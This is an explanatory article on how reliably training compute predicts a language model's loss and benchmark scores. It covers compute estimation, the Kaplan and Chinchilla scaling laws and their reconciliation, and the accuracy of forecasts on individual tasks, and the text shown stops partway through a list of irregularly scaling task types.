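# How Reliably Training Compute Predicts a Language Model's Capabilities

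## What are training compute, loss and downstream capability?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. During training, a program feeds the model batches of text and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Larger models and more training text both require more arithmetic. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

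Training compute attracts interest because it seems to indicate what the finished model can do, but the inference takes several steps. More compute, used well, lowers the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it did not see in training. Models with lower loss tend to do better on tasks such as answering science questions or writing programs, and researchers call this downstream capability. Models that do well on ordinary tasks may also have dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter for regulators, but they call it a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

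Developers need to predict a model's capabilities from compute because they must commit the money before the model exists. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast a test score of its largest Llama 3 model mainly from small runs, each with less than a three-thousandth of the compute. Regulators want a number that is available before anyone can test the finished model, which is why some laws set compute thresholds. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) judged in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that other measures serve this purpose worse. States that had agreed to limit AI would want to check each other's training runs without seeing code or data. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a small prototype for doing this, which works partly from a chip's power readings. A state monitoring a rival that has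 made no such agreement must rely on outward signs, such as satellite images of data centres.

### Counting operations from the model

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at that speed for a week.

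A simple formula gives the total for most language models. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computation that produces a prediction, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the result goes into a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition, so two FLOP per parameter per token. Then comes the backward pass, in which the training program works back through the model's layers to find out how each parameter should change. It costs about twice as much, for a reason given in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps records of training runs. At every layer the program has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, since the layer before needs the second result to do its own share.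 Each calculation is about as large as the forward pass. Two FLOP forward and four backward make six, and therefore

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters that the model uses per token, and D the number of tokens in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate, and it remains standard.

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its paper, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the figure Meta reports.

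The formula omits some computation, mainly part of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted amount grows with the length of text the model processes at once. For Llama 3.1 405B at 8,192 tokens, Kaplan and colleagues' fuller expression adds only about 4%, and NVIDIA's published operation count for the model is about 9% above 6N per token. At 131,072 tokens, the length Meta reached late in pretraining, the fuller expression would add two thirds. The formula therefore works well for ordinary pretraining but not for training on very long documents.

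A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so N in the formula must be the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses this number when it compares a dozen small models by compute. If a model has a trillion parameters and 40 billion are active for any one token, using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of 25.

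C also doesn't show how a developer divided compute between parameters and training tokens. In *ÜberWeb*'s comparison, SmolLM3-3B, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, and LFM-2.5-1.2B, with 1.2 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens, both come to about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Counting operations from the hardware

Someone who knows the chips but not the model can reach the same quantity by another route:

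C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation stays far below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta achieved 38 to 43% utilisation when training Llama 3.1 405B.

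The two methods agree fairly well when the developer publishes the details. Meta ran up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips at about 400 trillion FLOP per second each, and its model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the model. Multiplying the chip-hours by the speed per chip gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% more than 6ND. Lost time probably explains part of the difference, since Meta's paper reports 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone.

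For an outsider looking at a secretive developer the position is much worse. Typical utilisation lies between 30 and 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for its database, and the outsider usually has to assume a value; Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 of its models. The number format matters more. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one, so an observer who picks the wrong format is off by a factor of two before any other error enters. Then there are the chips and the calendar. For GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, Epoch AI put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite imagery, and the run at 90 to 165 days. The low ends multiply to 3.6 million chip-days and the high ends to 16.5 million. (Both extremes together are less likely than either alone, so this spread of more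 than four somewhat overstates the doubt.)

Epoch AI labels its estimates of training compute by their uncertainty. With 90% probability, a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports. Developers can make far more accurate estimates from their own logs, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask them for a figure accurate to within 30%.

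When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its test scores, by comparison with models whose compute is known. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they already depend on the scores. Epoch AI advises analysts to leave them out of such tests.

The Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that FLOP counts are becoming less comparable across chips because chip designs are diverging. This is a reasonable concern when comparing runs across hardware generations, though a factor of two matters less when the runs differ a hundredfold.

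### Loss and perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss is the average, over many positions in held-out text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

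Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39, or 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss by 0.1 would reduce the perplexity to about 3.6.

A second model that gave 0.25 to each of the three tokens would have the same loss, even though it was better on the hardest token and worse on the easiest. Because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them are routine, a model could get much better at predicting the few tokens that complete a proof while its loss barely changed.

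Losses per token are comparable only between models that divide text into tokens in the same way. Llama 3's tokens hold 3.94 characters of English on average, against 3.17 for Llama 2's, so a Llama 3 model that predicted each character as well as a Llama 2 model would have a loss per token about 24% higher. The test text must also be absent from the training data. OpenAI staff, in remarks excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, said that the company's private code works well as test text for this reason. One of them added that lower loss brings "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", which expresses the hope behind inferring capability from loss but is vague about which capabilities improve.

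### Stages of a model's life

Developers reduce loss mainly in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Post-training includes all later changes to the parameters. Meta post-trained Llama 3 on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers, and reports that this stage taught the model to use tools and strongly improved its coding and reasoning. The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP covers pretraining only.

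Whether to count post-training compute in the total is partly a matter of convention. Heim and Koessler advised leaving it out because in 2024 it was usually around 1% of pretraining compute. The Commission's guidelines include it for the most capable models, along with the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. For OpenAI's early o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated post-training compute at between 1 and 30% of the underlying model's compute.

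Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, and it is not counted in training compute. A forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token and 8 × 10^15 for a 10,000-token answer. Erben and colleagues list long reasoning during inference among the developments that have weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability.

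### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Raw percentages can mislead at both ends of the scale. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, the chance level. In Meta's results for GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, the smallest Llama 3 model scored 32.8% and the largest 51.1%. These scores become about 10 and 35 when rescaled so that chance level is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

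When a score is close to 100%, a gain of a few percentage points can be a large improvement. Researchers therefore often convert a score p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, because the error rate falls from 11% to 1%.

Any single benchmark is informative only for a while, since weak models all score near the bottom and strong ones all near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many of them on one scale, and Epoch AI maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The idea resembles the Elo ratings of chess, in which, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, puzzles can have ratings as well as players. Each model m has a capability C_m (a different C from the compute above), and each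 benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score p satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α_b (C_m − D_b)

The log-odds of the score rise linearly with capability, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

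A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90% after normalisation. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. The calculation does not use training compute, so any relation between ECI and compute is not built into the index.

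The ECI describes a model with one number, and Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot describe a model fully. In their fit, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, which inflates their ECI. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

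## How closely does training compute determine loss?

The step from training compute to loss is the most reliable of the steps that connect compute to dangerous capabilities. When a developer keeps its data and methods fixed and trains increasingly large models, the loss falls along a smooth curve. OpenAI used such a curve to forecast GPT-4's loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But each curve holds only for the data and methods used to produce it. Someone who knows only a model's training compute can make just a rough estimate of its loss, and must assume that the developer trained it well.

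### Two scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor always lowered the loss by the same percentage. When they spent the compute as efficiently as they could, the relation was

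L ∝ C^−0.05

so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. This held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The model's shape made little difference: they could vary the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss. Repeating a run with different random numbers changed the loss by roughly 0.02.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) examined how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a model with twice the parameters can train on only half the tokens. The paper concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and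 train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. In the following years, developers built very large models, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and analysed them in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For a given budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size and rose for smaller and larger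 models. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the runs. The three analyses found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively.

The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, a model four times larger. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, and its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75. Some of the difference may have other causes, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and its larger training set may have included more of the test text. A smaller test avoided both problems. Hoffmann and colleagues used 10^21 FLOP to train each of two models, one with 2.80 billion parameters, about the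 size they recommended, and one with 4.74 billion, about the size the older law recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why the two laws disagreed

The gap between the exponents greatly changes the recommended size of large models. For Gopher's compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives about 800 billion parameters, while the later study estimated the best size at 40 to 70 billion.

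Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far the program moves the parameters after each batch. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. The earlier team had planned this decay for runs of about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs stopped before the decay had taken effect and ended with a higher loss than they could have reached.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first copied the older method and got an exponent of about 0.84 on one of their two datasets. (The older team's raw exponent was 0.88, and its published 0.73 came from a correction for batch size.) Then they changed one thing at a time:

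- The older method left out the compute of the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. The omission understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the experiment and by roughly 90% for the smallest. Counting the last layer brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- Training starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero. The older warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, and the smallest models should have finished training before then. Shortening it gave 0.60.
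- The older batches held about half a million tokens each, so a small model on a small budget got only a few hundred updates. Choosing the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size gave 0.50.

Learning rate decay had little effect on the exponent. Matching the decay to each run's length lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final figure of 0.50 came from runs with no decay.

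*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar answer mostly by calculation. Pearce and Song took the loss formula from the Chinchilla study, simulated models as small as those in the older study, and left out the same parameters it had. The simulated data gave exponents between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the older study's published 0.73. The older result is therefore roughly what the newer law predicts for small models when those parameters are left out.

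Both teams found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but they disagreed about how to divide that compute. Their dispute shows how a fit can go wrong. Every fault that Porian and colleagues found affected the smallest models most, and those models sit at one end of the fitted curve, where errors can strongly affect its slope.

### A formula for loss

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

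L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

To find the best split of a compute budget C, replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b

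A larger N makes the second term smaller and the third larger. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

Both N and D are now powers of C. Putting them back into the formula, the second and third terms shrink at the same rate, and

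L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With these constants, the exponent is about −0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above E.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². A compute budget of 10^24 FLOP is then enough to train a model with 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, and the loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.15, or about 1.92. A budget of 10^25 FLOP is enough for 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and the loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.11, or about 1.85. So ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07, or 3.5%.

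These constants have since needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that they implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the other two analyses in the same study supported about 20. The team at Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. Their own fit was

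L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

which does imply about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The original fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants, as the Chinchilla team confirmed, and the paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the third term by about 13%.

With the refitted constants, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss in the example by about 0.05, from 1.96 to 1.91. At 10^25 FLOP, the losses predicted by the original and refitted constants differ by 0.06, about as much as a tenfold change in compute would produce, even though both sets of constants describe the same experiments. Most of the difference comes from E. Nobody can measure E directly, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it with a standard error of 0.03.

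E also explains why the 3.5% in the example is smaller than the 11% that Kaplan and colleagues reported. Their formula has no irreducible term. Applied to a loss of 1.92, it would predict 1.71 after a tenfold increase in compute, almost down to the original estimate of E. When loss is far above E, including the irreducible term changes the curve's shape very little. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects published scaling laws and finds that nearly all those without an irreducible term have an exponent of about 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their straight line couldn't continue forever, and expected it to break down at or before about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

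### The cost of a bad split

The same formula gives the loss for any other division of the budget. The table shows three ways to spend 10^24 FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 21 trillion | 2,600 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 0.17 trillion | 0.17 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

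Under either set of constants, a model with 20 tokens per parameter could reach the same loss as the trillion-parameter model with between a twelfth and a sixth of the compute. The actual difference in compute is probably larger. In the reconstructed data, the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five runs out of the fit because the formula could not describe them.

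The estimates from the two sets of constants differ more for the small model. It wastes about half its compute under the original constants and about six sevenths under the refitted ones. This case is the more relevant today because developers often reduce the cost of running a model by training a small one on far more text than is compute-optimal.

Moderate departures from the best split between parameters and training tokens require little extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Predicting loss from compute therefore doesn't require knowing the exact split, but it helps a great deal to know whether a model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter or thousands.

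### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

A formula can fit past runs well and still fail on the next one, so an advance forecast is a harder test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. The company trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. None of these models had more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the smallest had about a ten-billionth. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from it, and the final loss fell very close to the curve. (The company also forecast scores on part of a coding test.)

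This is strong evidence that a developer can predict its own model's loss across a factor of 10,000 in compute, but it is a single success that the developer chose to publish. The report shows the match on a chart without stating the prediction error, and it omits the model's size and compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

Other researchers have had less success with the Chinchilla formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on the original Chinchilla data. The formula fitted well when the researchers used all the runs. But when they fitted it only to the low-compute runs, it predicted the rest poorly, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The largest held-out budget was 50 times the largest used in the fit. *Skaling* (2026) suggests that the choice of runs is part of the problem. The Chinchilla formula explained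 more than 99% of the variation in loss on a full grid of model sizes and token counts, but about 95% on a sparser selection from the same data. Its error on the most distant runs was also about four times as large with the sparse selection. A formula that lets the effects of size and data interact did much better on that selection.

One likely reason OpenAI could extrapolate so much further is that it had an easier problem. It needed to predict only one curve, along which its engineers had scaled everything together, while the Chinchilla formula has to describe every combination of model size and data. OpenAI had also designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales.

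Loss also depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, which developers must choose before a run and tune largely by trial. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning a scaling law requires. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale and kept the best, no law was visible. With 16 combinations, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

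Small models need many trials because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying only a few settings therefore tends to leave small models further from their best loss than larger ones, which distorts the curve. The extra trials take little compute, since about 65,000 runs at 4 million parameters use as much as a single run at a billion.

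Porian and colleagues similarly found that a loss curve with an irreducible term extrapolated well from their fully tuned runs but badly from the others. They then trained a larger model with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the trend.

Even careful tuning leaves the irreducible loss uncertain. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. The laws worked about one order of magnitude beyond the data, and they advise against choosing between two designs by extrapolating much further.

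### What has to stay the same

A scaling law describes models trained on the same mix of data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for the same formula fitted to C4, a dataset of filtered web pages. With these constants, the best model size at Gopher's budget is 70 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion under the original constants. In the worked example, the C4 constants give a loss of 2.01 at 10^24 FLOP and 1.96 at 10^25. This drop of about 0.05 is the same as with the refitted Chinchilla constants, but the loss at each budget is 0.05 higher. Compute therefore predicts the difference in loss between two models from one series better than it predicts the loss of either.

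It is difficult to tell which of two models has the lower loss when they were trained on different data, because both must be tested on the same text and the choice of text can affect the result. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two web datasets, measuring loss first on ordinary web text and then on program code. On one question-answering task, changing the test text alone reversed which dataset seemed to give better performance at a given loss.

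The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, must also stay the same. Llama 3's change of tokenizer alone would shift the loss per token by several times the 3.5% reduction that tenfold compute produces in the worked example. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring loss per character or per byte.

Errors in the compute figure matter less. A threefold error changes the predicted loss by only 0.03 to 0.04 around 10^24 FLOP, with the original constants and 20 tokens per parameter.

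## How well does loss predict scores on particular tasks?

A model with lower loss usually scores higher on tests, but its score on a particular test is much harder to predict than its loss. Researchers have used small models to predict a larger model's average score across many tasks to within a few percent. The same methods have predicted scores on some individual tests almost as well, but were far off on others. Most of the accurate predictions come from series of models trained on the same data with the same methods. Models trained on different data can differ widely in ability even when their compute and loss are equal.

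### From compute to loss to accuracy

Loss on general text covers every kind of writing, so forecasters often use the model's loss on a test's correct answers instead. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines this task loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer when shown the question, divided by the answer's length in bytes to reduce the effect of the tokenizer. Task loss is useful because it can improve regularly even while a model scores no better than chance. One model in *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a test of grade-school science, but its loss on the correct answers still followed a regular curve.

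The forecaster fits two curves to the results of small models. The loss curve has the same form as the Chinchilla formula and gives task loss L from the number of parameters N and training tokens D. The accuracy curve is S-shaped and gives accuracy from task loss:

accuracy = f + r/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

When the loss is high, the model is guessing and its accuracy is near the floor f. As the loss falls, accuracy climbs and then levels off near f + r. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the climb, and k sets its steepness. To forecast the large model's accuracy, the researcher enters its N and D into the loss curve, then enters the resulting loss into the accuracy curve.

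Errors in the loss curve and the accuracy curve can add up. For a four-option test with f = 0.25, r = 0.75, k = 5 and L₀ = 1, the accuracy curve gives 72% at a loss of 0.90. If the loss curve is 7% too high and gives 0.963 instead, the forecast drops to 66%. If the accuracy curve is also wrong, and the real model scores 76% at a loss of 0.90, the forecast is 10 points too low. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. At a loss of 1.80, where the accuracy curve is nearly flat, the same 7% error would move the forecast by less than one point.

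Bhagia and colleagues measured these errors on real models. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 training tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to forecast the scores of two larger OLMo 2 models with the same data mix. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for these two models. The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the true values.

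| Test | Subject | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error of the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | everyday physics | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | what happens next in a scene | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | social situations | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | general common sense | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
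| ARC-Easy | school science | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On PIQA, MMLU, HellaSwag and Social IQa, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Across all eight tests, the forecasts missed by about 4 points on average. The two errors added up on ARC-Challenge but partly cancelled on Social IQa, so some of the accuracy there was luck.

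Noise explains some of the differences in error between tests. The team recorded how much the task loss of one of its largest ladder models fluctuated near the end of training, and tests with more fluctuation tended to have larger errors in the accuracy curve (correlation 0.82). Small tests are also noisy. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 2 points.

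The prediction error also depends on which loss is used. When the team replaced task loss with ordinary loss on C4, the error fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge but rose from 2.0% to 6.2% on Social IQa. A forecaster would not have known in advance which loss to use for each test.

Meta used the same chain of curves to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC-Challenge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the model scored slightly above the forecast. This was one forecast on one test, and the ladder's large miss on the same test suggests that such accuracy is hard to count on.

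### Forecasting the score directly

Some researchers leave out loss and fit a curve straight from compute to the score. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python programs. The company fitted the curve

average of −ln(pass rate) ∝ C^(−β)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its forecasts before training finished. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, judging from the smaller models' results. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

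The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. If a small model almost never solves a problem, nobody can estimate the logarithm of its pass rate, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. The result is good evidence that a developer can forecast improvement on tasks its small models sometimes solve, but it doesn't cover tasks they always fail, which matter more to anyone watching for new abilities.

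Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested the direct approach more widely. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and fitted a similar curve for each of twelve benchmarks:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. If α were 0.2, a model scoring 50% would reach 65% with ten times the compute and 76% with a hundred times.

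Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and checked them on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 4.7% of the true score. It was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.6%, and largest on LBPP, a set of programming problems, at 13%. When they compared the direct method with the two-curve chain, the average error was 2.0% for the direct method and 6.4% for the chain. This comparison seems to cover only five multiple-choice tests, because 2.0% is the average of the direct method's errors on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. They attribute the chain's larger error to errors compounding across its two curves.

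Bhagia and colleagues, by contrast, missed by more than 30 points on average when they predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step. Much of the disagreement is probably because their forecast was harder. Their large models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model, and trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter. The direct method succeeded when the ratio was a constant 20 tokens per parameter and the extrapolation was much shorter.

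### Averages are easier than single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three web datasets, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They found that the average error rate over 17 tasks fell regularly with loss on C4:

error rate = ε − k e^(−γL)

They fitted this curve and a loss curve to six small models for each dataset. Together, the six took a twentieth of the compute of the model they wanted to forecast, which had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens. The table gives each forecast's error as a percentage of the true error rate.

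| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

An error of 82% means that the forecast was either nearly double the true error rate or less than a fifth of it. The forecast of the average was much more accurate because forecasts that were too high on some tasks offset forecasts that were too low on others. This helps a developer comparing two datasets, but not someone worried about one particular ability.

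The method is also less exact than the 0.05% figure suggests. When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest of the six small models from the accuracy fit, the error for the RedPajama model rose to 10.64%. For another RedPajama model, with 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 900 billion tokens, the error was 3.6%. Forecasting scores also took about eleven times as much compute as forecasting loss, and the error in the loss forecasts was 0.7% for both models.

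### Tasks that scale irregularly

The 17 tasks came from a larger set of 46. Gadre and colleagues had kept only those on which a model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

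- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction, for example rising and then falling.
- Noisy: the score improves overall, but with so much scatter that a forecast would be unreliable.
- Trendless: the score has no visible relation to loss.
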